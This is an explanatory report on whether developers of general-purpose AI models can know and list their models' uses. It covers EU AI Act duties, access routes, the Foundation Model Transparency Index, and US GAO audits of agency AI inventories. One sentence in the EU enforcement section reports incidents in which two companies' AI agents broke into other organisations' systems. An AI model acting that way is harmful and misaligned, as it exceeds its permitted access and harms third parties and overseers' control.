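# Can Developers of General-Purpose AI Models List How Their Models Are Used?

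## What it means to list the uses of a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a familiar example. The same model may draft a wedding speech for one customer and sort insurance claims for another, though its developer chose neither task. Legislators, auditors and researchers keep asking what people use these models for, because the harm a model can do depends heavily on where people use it. Some governments compile lists of the AI uses in their own agencies, and some developers analyse samples of the conversations on their servers. Whether either amounts to a list of a model's uses depends on what counts as a use and who can observe one.

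The question of what a model would be used for hardly arose for older AI, because developers built each model for a particular task. A team that wanted a program to approve loans, for example, collected past loan decisions and trained a model on them. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes how builders start from a task, express it as inputs paired with correct answers, and aim for a system that gives correct answers on new inputs. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes model and use in that period as "effectively one and the same".

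### The model and the people around it

Much of the vocabulary comes from the European Union's AI Act. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a model is general-purpose if it shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds, as a rule of thumb, that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model can also qualify below that threshold or fail to qualify above it. Generality here means breadth, so a fairly weak model can still be general-purpose. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose AI from "frontier" AI, the most capable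 subset.

Under the Act, AI *systems* have an "intended purpose", the use their maker has in mind. The definition of a general-purpose *model* doesn't include an intended purpose and depends entirely on what the model can do. According to *Recital 97* of the Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts.

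The developer is the company or group that trains a model and releases it. The Act uses the term "provider", which also covers companies that market finished systems under their own name. A downstream provider is a company that builds a model, usually someone else's, into its own product. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system for its own purposes. The legal definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so someone who asks a chatbot about their own rash is a user but not legally a deployer.

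### Capability, task and use case

A capability is something a model can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A task is what a user asks the model to do in one exchange, such as summarising a document. A use case is a task done for a particular purpose in a particular setting.

*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) points out that one task may draw on several capabilities and that one capability is used in many tasks. Summarising a contract, for example, takes reading comprehension, some legal vocabulary and the ability to write briefly, and each of these is also used in many other requests. A developer's test results measure capabilities, so they cannot replace a record of use. They don't even set an outer limit on how people use the model, since people also use models for things the models do badly.

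The difference between a task and a use case matters for governance because the same task can carry different risks. Piorkowski and colleagues compare summarising a film review for personal use, which may be low risk, with summarising a legal contract, which may be high risk. The model may be the same in both cases, with the same small rate of false statements. An error in the review summary might lead someone to watch a film they don't enjoy, but an error about the termination clause in a lease could lead to someone losing their home.

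According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the use cases on the Act's high-risk list combine a purpose, an AI capability, a deployer and a subject (the person affected). Suppose a housing charity uses a model to summarise leases so that it can advise tenants on signing them. The purpose is to give that advice, the capability is summarising text, the deployer is the charity and the subject is the tenant. Only the capability reliably shows in the text of the request to the model.

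The length of any list of uses also depends at least as much on how finely the uses are described as on the model. Piorkowski and colleagues reserve "use case" for a whole domain, such as hiring and promotion, and call a specific problem, such as analysing videos of job interviews, a "use". *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives more extreme examples. If "social media" counts as one use case, a system that serves it looks very general, but a routine for encrypting data should then look even more general. If the description is "next-token prediction" (guessing the next fragment of text), a language model has roughly one use.

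A finite list of tasks can come close to complete. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) sorts user requests into 57 types, based on 1,193 public conversations between people and chatbots. As a final check, the lead author labelled 294 new conversations, and all 1,247 user messages in them fitted the categories. But the categories describe only the observable request, because the user's motive often can't be determined from the text. In one of the conversations, a user asks three times for malicious software. Those requests fall under "functional content generation", and so would a request for a harmless script. A regulator would therefore not learn much about use cases from the taxonomy.

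### Four routes from model to user

The first thing that decides what a developer can observe is who runs the machines, and the second is what the contracts allow.

When people use the developer's own app, such as a chatbot website, every message passes through servers the developer controls. The developer can in principle analyse all of these messages, within its privacy promises, but it cannot observe what users do with the answers.

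With an enterprise licence, an organisation buys the app for its staff. The traffic still runs through the vendor's servers, but the contract limits who may see it. Microsoft (2024), for instance, promises customers of its Copilot assistants that it will keep their prompts and responses private and will not disclose them to third parties without permission.

Other companies' software sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API). Every request leaves a usage record, even if nobody reads the content. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the contents of this record as the number of input and output tokens (short fragments of text) and, for some models, the number of tokens spent on reasoning. The provider returns the record to the caller, bills by the token counts and keeps the record with the request logs. A developer could tell from these records that one account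 sends thousands of short, uniform requests every night, which suggests an automated process, but could only guess what the process is for.

Many API customers go through a cloud host, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft that sells access to other companies' models. What the developer can see then depends on the host's terms, which differ even within one host. Microsoft states that prompts and outputs for what it calls Azure Direct Models, which include OpenAI's, are not available to OpenAI or any other model developer. According to *Clarification Need* (Meyer, 2026), a customer's question on Microsoft's forum that summarises the company's documentation, Anthropic processes prompts to its Claude models on the same platform on its own infrastructure, while Microsoft handles identity and billing.

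AWS's support article *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* gives the general rule that Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, does not pass customers' data to model developers. AWS's *Data retention* page now describes a setting under which Amazon may keep the data and share it with the developer, and certain models require that setting. Customers can also choose zero retention, in which case the developer receives nothing. Whether a developer can see a given request therefore depends on the model and the customer's configuration. The security analysts at Securosis objected to the change, arguing that regulated companies and European organisations had used Bedrock because it was neutral.

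The last route is downloading open weights, the trained parameters that a developer publishes so that anyone can run the model on their own machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that after the download, the developer has no central point from which to observe use and cannot take the model back. Indirect signals remain, such as misuse of comparable models behind an API, or modified versions that people post publicly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends looking to the sites that host models, which can count downloads or queries. These counts would help developers estimate the scale of use, but a download count cannot distinguish a hobbyist who tried the model once from a ministry that runs it all day.

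### One clinic, seen from four places

Suppose a clinic buys a scheduling product. Receptionists paste patients' messages into it, and it proposes an appointment for each. The software firm that makes the product sends each message through a cloud host's API to a language model that another company developed. The firm is the downstream provider and the clinic is the deployer.

If the host withholds prompts, the developer presumably learns little more than its total sales through that host, which combine the clinic's usage with everyone else's. If the host shares prompts, the developer receives patients' messages and an instruction to return a time slot, from which it could infer medical scheduling. It would still not know what the receptionist did with the proposed slot, or which clinic was involved unless a message named it.

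The host's customer is the software firm, and the host has records of the firm's account, choice of model, token counts and bill. The clinic has no account with the host and may not appear anywhere in its records.

The software firm knows more. It has the instructions it wrote for the model, the names of the clinics that pay for the product, and whatever logs it keeps. It knows the product proposes appointments, but it may well not know that one clinic treats the proposals as drafts while another books them in the order they arrive, without anyone reading the messages.

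That last fact distinguishes calendar work from deciding which patient a doctor sees first, and only the clinic has it. But the clinic may not know which model the product uses, or that it uses one at all, so no party knows the whole use case. Piorkowski and colleagues describe the same problem in the development of AI systems, where knowledge is spread over so many roles that probably no single one has all of it. The law requires the developer to tell firms like this one about the model's intended tasks, capabilities and limits, but to list the model's uses, the developer needs information from the firm and the clinic.

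### A complete list, a list of known uses, an estimate

People who ask for "the uses" of a model may want any of three different things.

A complete list would contain every use case. For a general-purpose model, this seems impossible by any method, and not only because data is missing. People can think of new uses at any time and don't need permission to try them. Bengio and colleagues define "open-ended domains" as settings with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use a system. Even a developer that read every message would not know the purposes and settings that the messages leave out.

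A more modest kind of list is the use-case inventory, in which an organisation writes down the AI uses it knows it has. The clinic could produce one in an afternoon. A use missing from the inventory may not exist or may not have been reported, so the reader has to judge how thoroughly the compilers looked.

An estimate of how use is distributed gives the share of use in each category, such as writing help or programming, rather than naming individual uses. Usage studies make these estimates from samples of real interactions. The idea behind them, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* puts it, is that models that could in theory serve almost every domain have a more particular pattern of use in practice. An estimate can show that a kind of use is common, but it cannot reliably show that a rare one is absent.

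### Four tests of meaningful evidence

These answers are meaningful if someone could reasonably act on them, which depends on four properties of the evidence.

Coverage is the share of all actual use that a source of evidence covers. When coverage is low, the true share of a particular use can be very uncertain. Suppose half of a model's use happens in the developer's own app, and a study of the app finds that 2% of conversations concern health. Health's share of all use is then at least 1% (if nobody outside the app asks about health) and at most 51% (if everybody does). In general, with coverage *c* and an observed share *s*, the true share lies between *cs* and *cs* + (1 − *c*). At 90% coverage, the same finding would put health's share between 1.8% and 11.8%. Researchers can narrow the range further only by assuming something about the use they have not observed.

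Resolution is how finely a source distinguishes one use from another. A category called "summarising" is too broad to separate the film review from the lease. Resolution tends to rise and coverage to fall along the chain from developer to deployer. The developer may have millions of conversations but only a rough label for each. The clinic can describe its own use in full detail but knows nothing about anyone else's.

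Timeliness is how well the evidence matches present use. Shelby and colleagues based their taxonomy on two public collections of conversations, dated 2023 and 2024, and expect new types of request to appear as the technology changes. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues described AI agents, which carry out multi-step work with little supervision, as increasingly common across industries. Usage shares calculated from 2023 chat logs would probably greatly understate the use of agents.

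The remaining test is whether an outsider can check the result. Shelby and colleagues did not calculate a formal measure of agreement between the people who labelled their conversations, and a single author labelled the final test set. This would be a serious weakness if the conversations were private, but they are public, so anyone who doubts the labels can redo them. A developer's study of its own private logs may have far better coverage and more careful labelling, but outsiders cannot check the labels because they cannot see the conversations.

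## What the law asks developers to say about use, and what they disclose

European law requires a developer to write down what it made its model for, which it can do even if it sees little of how people use the model.

### Intended purpose

Most of the AI Act's rules for AI systems start from the system's "intended purpose", which under Article 3 includes the specific context and conditions of use. Providers define this purpose in their instructions, technical documentation and advertising. EU law on medical devices works in a similar way, so a company that sells a phone app for counting steps has different duties from one that sells nearly the same app for detecting heart disease.

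Under the AI Act, software that filters job applications is high-risk because its provider intends it for recruitment, and the provider has to record that purpose. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the documentation of a high-risk system must contain, and the first item includes the intended purpose.

Requiring a company to state the context and conditions of use works when the company that makes the software also decides what job it does. A firm that makes scheduling software for a clinic can state that its product proposes appointments for patients. The developer of the underlying language model can't be that specific without leaving out nearly all of its other customers, so it would have to name either thousands of contexts or none.

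The Act therefore sets a different requirement for models. *Annex XI* (2024) requires the developer to document the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of AI system it can be built into. Both are much less specific than an intended purpose. A task can be described without saying where it will be done, and a list of possible systems describes what the model can do more than how it is used. A developer could list "chatbots, search tools and coding assistants", and a regulator would still not know whether anyone had built a medical chatbot.

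Products like ChatGPT fall in between because they are systems with no single purpose. Article 25 of the Act applies when somebody gives such a system a riskier purpose than its maker did. If a hospital sets up a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients staff see first, a use on the Act's high-risk list, the hospital takes on the legal duties of a provider. That seems sensible, because the hospital chose the purpose. But the rule doesn't require the hospital to tell the chatbot's developer, so the developer's description of its product stays the same.

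### What a model's developer must write down

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to prepare two sets of documents. One is for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models) and national authorities, who can ask to see it. The other is for downstream providers, who, according to the Commission's *Recital 101*, need to understand a model well to build it into their products and meet their own legal obligations.

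The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents of the documentation for downstream providers, which largely match those in Annex XI. Both annexes list the intended tasks, the kinds of system the model can be integrated into, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the methods of distribution and technical details such as the architecture. Neither includes the number of users, the industries they work in or what they do with the model. The methods of distribution come closest, since they show which of the four routes to users the developer has opened, but not how much use goes through each.

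An acceptable use policy lists what users may and may not do with a developer's model, and is usually part of the terms of service. It shows some of the uses the developer has thought about, such as writing fake campaign messages, but whether a policy bans a use is no evidence of whether anyone has tried it. The Act requires developers to document any policy that applies, but doesn't require them to have one.

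Most large developers meet these duties through the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary and was drafted by independent experts. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, where checkboxes beside each entry show whether the information goes to the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. In the copy posted by the compliance firm IBF Solutions, the acceptable use policy goes to all three. The developer can link to the policy, attach it or state that none exists.

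The form also has an entry for intended uses, where the developer can list either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts or prohibits. The examples of intended uses include translation, programming assistance, scheduling, customer support and, more broadly, a variety of natural language tasks. "Scheduling" would cover both a clinic that treats the model's proposals as drafts and a clinic that books them without reading them.

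Outsiders may never see a completed form. The Code only encourages signatories to consider making some of the information public.

Article 53 exempts developers from both sets of documents if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and "the information on model usage". The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). "Information on model usage" presumably means information on how to use the model, not usage statistics, because a developer cannot collect statistics on what everyone does with weights it has released.

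### Where actual use comes in

The Act touches on actual use in a few places. When the Commission decides whether to classify a model as posing systemic risk, Annex XIII lets it consider the number of registered end users. Under the same annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Both criteria count users regardless of what they use the model for, whether that is marketing copy or credit decisions.

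The Code's safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, goes further by committing signatories to monitor their models after release. It suggests methods such as privacy-preserving analysis of logs and watching public forums for patterns of use. This is the closest the European rules come to requiring developers to study real use. But the monitoring is meant to find dangerous uses, so a developer could comply fully without working out what share of its traffic is for homework.

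The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how those systems perform after sale, some of which may come from deployers. It doesn't require providers to share this data with the developers of the models inside the systems.

### What applies at the end of 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can now request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until 2027 to comply.

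The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. National Law Review reports that the amendment did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. But it postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and for those inside regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). So the part of the Act that requires a provider to state a specific purpose mostly does not apply yet, while the part that accepts a list of tasks is already enforceable.

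The omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. This could matter for evidence about use, because one regulator can then question one company about both the model and the app.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

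By October, Virkkunen was including use in her description of the requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, quotes her as saying they covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The requests followed incidents in which the two companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, so the Office was probably asking how the companies watch for dangerous behaviour. This may be the first time a regulator has invoked the Act to ask how a model is used after release.

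The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how downstream providers can also complain if a developer breaks the rules. A software firm could complain that it never received the list of intended tasks, but not that the developer doesn't know how its customers use the model, because that isn't a breach.

### California and New York

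California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the EU's rule-of-thumb threshold for a general-purpose model. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a short report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. This report is public, whereas the EU's documentation goes to authorities and business customers. The content is much the same, since both require intended uses.

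The one exception in the California law is that the largest developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. A developer knows far more about how its own staff use its models than about how anyone else does.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, focuses on safety plans and incident reporting. Neither state requires developers to publish figures on how people use their models. The American rules that require lists of actual uses apply to federal agencies, which must inventory their own AI.

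### What developers publish

Developers often release a new model with a model card or system card that describes the model and how they tested it. Meta's model card for Llama 4 (2025) gives the intended use as commercial and research use in multiple languages. It is slightly more specific about individual versions, listing assistant-like chat and reasoning about images for one and general text generation for another. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) recommends the model for applications that require capabilities such as advanced coding and handling long inputs, which a law firm and a game studio could both need.

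Neither card reports how people use the model, and a card published on launch day can't. It could report how people used the previous version, but this is not standard practice.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a yearly scoring of AI companies by researchers at Stanford and other universities ("foundation model" means nearly the same as "general-purpose model"). The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving a company a point for each piece of information it disclosed clearly enough. Two team members separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion and then let the companies respond.

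Twelve of the indicators deal directly with use. Five, under "usage data", cover how much people use the model, what they use it for, where they are, which distribution channels the developer has data on and how long it keeps that data. The other seven, under "impact", cover the main products built on the model, how many people use them, the largest business and government customers, and any assessment of the benefits. Another five indicators concern the acceptable use policy. The table shows how many points each company earned.

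| Company | Usage data (of 5) | Impact (of 7) | Acceptable use policy (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| IBM | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Midjourney | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Google | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 3 |

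On average, companies earned 25% of the points for usage data, 29% for impact and 69% for acceptable use policies. Every company stated which uses it allows and forbids, but companies earned only about half the points for disclosing how they enforce the policy, how often they do so and how the rules vary by region. Enforcement statistics would at least show how many forbidden uses a developer had caught.

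After discussions with companies, Wan and colleagues decided to award points for usage data when a developer says that it lacks the information and names the party that holds it. Writer and IBM, which sell mainly to businesses, both said that they lack key information from deployers about how much customers use their models and for what. Writer still received full marks for usage data, including the point for the amount of use, although the team found that no company gives detailed statistics on that. At least some of Writer's five points therefore presumably reward a clear statement that it lacks the information. This is reasonable for a transparency index, but it means that the scores do not show which developers have a list of uses.

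Anthropic's three points, by contrast, come from published studies of what people ask its Claude models to do, including an analysis of a million conversations.

Some of the zeros may mean that a company didn't take part, rather than that it refused to answer a question about use. Seven companies filled in their own reports, and the team compiled the other six from public material. The companies that filled in their own scored about twice as high overall, partly because they revealed things that had not been public. But Google and Meta submitted reports and still scored zero for usage data. Google explained some of its gaps by saying that downstream impact is hard to measure.

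Comparing years is even harder. The average overall score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, but the team kept only nine indicators unchanged in 2025, and the set of companies changed too. Seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 went down, so some of the fall probably reflects real changes in what companies disclose. There is no usable trend for use in particular, since only two of its twelve indicators come from earlier editions. The first two editions found developers opaque about downstream impact, so the 2025 result is not surprising.

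Wan and colleagues do find specific cases of companies disclosing less than they used to. In its system card for GPT-4, OpenAI described how reviewers and automated classifiers look for policy violations, and how staff investigate odd patterns in API traffic to learn about new kinds of abuse. In the card for its later model o3, OpenAI wrote little more on this subject than that the model can refuse to generate certain images.

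The companies score well where the law or ordinary business practice already expects a document, such as terms of use. They disclose least about the properties of their training data, earning 15% of the points. Among topics that don't concern how the model is built, they score lowest on usage data. The Index's team thinks the AI Act's Code of Practice came too late to have affected the 2025 scores. Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's leaders, also helped write the Code's transparency chapter, so the Index and the Code are not entirely independent views of what developers should disclose.

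### Can a developer do better than "a variety of tasks"?

The argument for a vague statement of purpose is that any precise one would be false. The law defines these models by their generality, and people find new uses without asking the developer. If a developer listed twelve intended uses and customers found a thirteenth, either the list would be wrong or the customers would be using the model improperly. If the developer then enforced the list, it would no longer be selling a general-purpose model. A rule requiring a full list would probably lead lawyers to write very long lists that try to cover everything and that nobody reads.

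The objection to a statement that covers every use is that it gives nobody any information. A software firm that wants to know whether a model is suitable for sorting patients' messages learns nothing from "natural language tasks". A regulator can't use the phrase to show that a use was unintended, because it covers every use of a language model. Earlier editions of the Index had the same problem, because they gave companies points for describing their models' capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation". Wan and colleagues stopped giving these points because they did not think such descriptions were useful.

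A company now earns a point on the index if it lists the capabilities it specifically optimised for during post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed such a list. This suggests an alternative to listing uses, because a developer that has spent months training its model on programming exercises can say so without predicting what anyone will do with the model. Developers can also be precise about exclusions, as the Code's form allows. A customer can follow, and a regulator can check, an instruction such as "Do not use this model to diagnose patients", even if the same is not true of "use this model for anything else".

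The generality of these models is a good reason not to require a complete list of intended uses, but it doesn't justify giving only a single vague sentence. Even the best statement would describe only the uses the developer had in mind. A company might train its model mainly for programming and find that half its users want relationship advice.

The argument also doesn't apply to uses that have already happened. The nonprofit Partnership on AI recommends that developers share activity data, total chat time, information on downstream applications, and usage by geography, sector and use case. A developer can report whatever it has observed in these categories without predicting anything, but no law described here requires it to publish that information.

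## Audits of government AI inventories

The US federal government has provided the longest test of whether an organisation can list its own AI uses. Civilian agencies have had to compile use-case inventories since 2020, and auditors have checked them several times. As deployers, agencies employ the people who use the AI, choose its purposes and sign the contracts. A developer is usually further from the users, often with a software firm and a cloud host in between. The audits therefore give some idea of the best results a developer could expect from simply asking its customers.

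### What an agency has to write down

An executive order of December 2020 told agencies to inventory their unclassified, nonsensitive uses of AI, including planned ones. Two years later, Congress put this requirement into law in the Advancing American AI Act, which also requires agencies to publish their inventories. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, decides what the inventories contain. In April 2025, the second Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's rules on government AI but kept the inventory requirement.

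OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) contains the current instructions. It defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, which is close to the term's meaning here. Each entry is a spreadsheet row in which the agency describes, in its own words, the problem the AI should solve, the expected benefits and the outputs. The agency picks from set answers for fields such as the topic, the stage of development (pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired) and whether the use involves personal data.

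A use counts as "high-impact" if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety, job or benefits. Once a high-impact use is fully deployed, the agency must also answer questions about testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, staff training and appeals.

The form has a field for the vendor's name but none for the underlying model, and the vendor may be a software firm that built its product on another company's model. The form also has no field for the number of users. A developer that read every federal inventory would find some of its own models and miss others, and it couldn't tell how widely the listed systems were used.

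The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit inventories. Other agencies may leave out AI in national security systems and most basic and applied research. They send OMB a full list and publish a shorter one without the details the law protects from disclosure. OMB says agencies may not withhold an entry just to avoid embarrassment.

### Errors in the first inventories

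The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compared the fiscal year 2022 AI inventories of 23 large civilian agencies with the official instructions. Twenty agencies reported a total of 1,241 uses, and three reported none.

Fifteen of the 20 inventories had gaps or errors. Thirteen agencies left out required information, such as which office was responsible. Nine agencies wrote in their own answers to the multiple-choice question about stage of development, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, which wrote "FDA approved" for one use. Nine included research projects that they should have left out. These made up 277 entries, more than a fifth of the total. Four listed some uses twice. The Departments of Homeland Security and State included things that they later decided were not AI, 15 of them at State.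 The five agencies whose inventories had no gaps or errors listed only 19 entries between them.

The number of entries was a poor measure of use. Agencies confirmed that 228 entries, or 18% of the list, were in use. They marked 516 as planned and gave no stage for another 346.

Most of the explanations were ordinary. Veterans Affairs officials said that none of the set answers fitted and that the form had no "other" option. The State Department had included research projects because it expected them to come into use. Clearer forms and a second reader would presumably fix most of these problems, but when GAO returned to nine of the 15 agencies in 2025, none had fully carried out its recommendation to correct the inventory.

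GAO's method could find faults in the entries that agencies submitted, but it was not suited to finding uses that they had left out. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, was one of the three agencies that reported no AI. According to *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* (2026), an article in the federal technology news site FedScoop, GAO later learned that the SBA had deployed a machine-learning tool in 2021 to combat loan fraud. At least one of the three reports of no AI was therefore probably wrong.

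### What counts as a use

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared the 2023 and 2024 inventories of 11 agencies. The number of uses listed rose from 571 to 1,110. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose from 32 to 282. GAO's staff identified these from the entries' names and summaries and asked the agencies to confirm them. Of the 282, 84 were only proposals and agencies were still buying or building another 75, so more than half were not yet in use.

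Three agencies' totals fell in the same year, according to GAO. They dropped from 178 to 79 at the Department of Energy, from 33 to 18 at NASA and from four to two at the Office of Personnel Management. Energy and NASA officials said the 2024 instructions had lowered their counts by clarifying the definition of research and development.

Both totals rose sharply a year later. The table lists the 2025 figures, from FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* (2026), alongside those from GAO's two audits.

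| Agency | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 390 | 33 | 18 | 425 |
| Energy | 117 | 178 | 79 | 340 |
| Health and Human Services | 87 | 157 | 271 | more than 425 |
| Veterans Affairs | 40 | 40 | 229 | more than 300 |

A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the number jumped to 425 because the new list included research projects that the agency had not reported before, and that NASA's actual use had not changed much. The earlier fall from 390 probably also came from a change in reporting, since NASA was one of the agencies that GAO had faulted for listing research.

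Federal agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses in 2025, up from 2,133 the year before. NASA and the Department of Energy account for nearly half of that increase. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the data, said the growth probably reflected both new uses and better reporting, along with NASA's contribution.

The definition of AI has changed as well. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, notes that in 2023 agencies had to list every regression model (a standard statistical method for predicting one quantity from others), however simple, but in 2024 they did not. An agency could therefore have removed dozens of entries from its inventory that year while still using all the same models.

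Even with fixed definitions, an agency and its auditors can count AI uses differently. One entry in the IRS inventory covered a tool the agency had built to select tax returns for research audits. Two other units had since adopted it to choose which taxpayers to audit for suspected errors. GAO considered these three uses, because the units deal with different taxpayers and each setting may bring its own risks. IRS officials considered them one use, because the goal was similar throughout.

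GAO's way of counting is better for managing risk, because mistakes that are tolerable when a tool picks tax returns for a study would be unfair to a taxpayer facing an audit. But the IRS's reading is plausible too, and nothing in the tool itself determines which is correct.

### Uses that nobody had written down

The IRS audit is the most informative of the series because GAO looked for missing uses as well as faulty entries. The IRS had 126 active uses on its internal list in June 2025, up from the 10 it had reported in August 2022. Much of that growth came from new uses, but some came from older uses that the IRS listed late. It had started 43 uses before August 2022 that it added to its internal list only in 2023 or later. In November 2022, it began work on a system to spot possible insider threats among its staff, but it didn't list the system until June 2025.

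Contractors caused some of the worst gaps. ID.me, which verifies taxpayers' identities for the IRS, was using AI to do so, and the IRS officials in charge told GAO they hadn't known. The inventory also omitted several AI tools that IRS criminal investigators had from contractors for gathering online information. The officials responsible knew about the inventory but didn't know it applied to tools bought from contractors.

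About 80% of the AI uses on the IRS's list involve a contractor. In 2025 the agency had still not searched thousands of older contract documents for AI. A search for the word "AI" would miss some cases, because contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology.

Vendors also add AI to products without being asked. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes how the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying, acquired software for tracking building maintenance. The vendor included a customer-service chatbot that was not among the agency's requirements. An official who bought maintenance software might not think to report it as an AI use. General-purpose models make such cases more likely, since a software firm can use one to add a chatbot to almost any product.

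Staff turnover also harms inventories, because much of what an agency knows about its AI is not written down. In early 2025 the IRS team that maintains the inventory lost more than three quarters of its people, including contractors. It stopped its quality reviews and began to accept entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials said they preferred partial entries to none, which seems right in the circumstances. As a result, 62 entries had at least one quality problem, and over a quarter of all entries did not state what the use was supposed to achieve.

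GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of AI in small-business programmes, found that the Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first AI inventory in March 2026. Officials could not work out why the agency hadn't published one earlier, because the responsible staff had left and there was too little documentation.

The Small Business Administration had a 2024 internal list of 21 uses. By March 2025, it had retired, paused or never deployed each of them. Its first public inventory listed seven other projects, all at an early stage, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to report retired uses, but defines them as uses that appeared in the previous year's inventory. Read literally, this means an agency does not have to report that it stopped a use it never listed.

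### Exemptions and incentives

Agencies deliberately leave some uses out of their public inventories. Of the 126 uses on the IRS's internal list, 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research. In the 2022 inventories, agencies cleared 888 of the 1,241 entries for release, and the Department of Energy cleared none of its 117. Records that advocacy groups obtained through a lawsuit show that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ran about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public inventory listed 23, according to Lawfare, a legal and national security publication.

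At both the IRS and ICE, the public inventory thus covered about half of the AI uses the agency knew about.

Agencies can have good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how the IRS detects fraud would help people commit it. GAO suggested that the IRS describe sensitive law enforcement tools briefly and generally on its main internal list and keep the details on a separate one. But agencies have also withheld uses without giving a reason. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) mentions an audit in which Homeland Security's inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) found 66 unpublished uses with no formal justification.

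Agencies also have an incentive not to label a use "high-impact". An agency that applies the label must test the system, assess its impact and monitor it, and had to have these practices in place by April 2026 or stop using the system. FedScoop reports that several agencies revised their inventories around the deadline, and that some removed the label. In the 2025 inventories, agencies reported 110 uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but that the agencies decided were not. Many justified this by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

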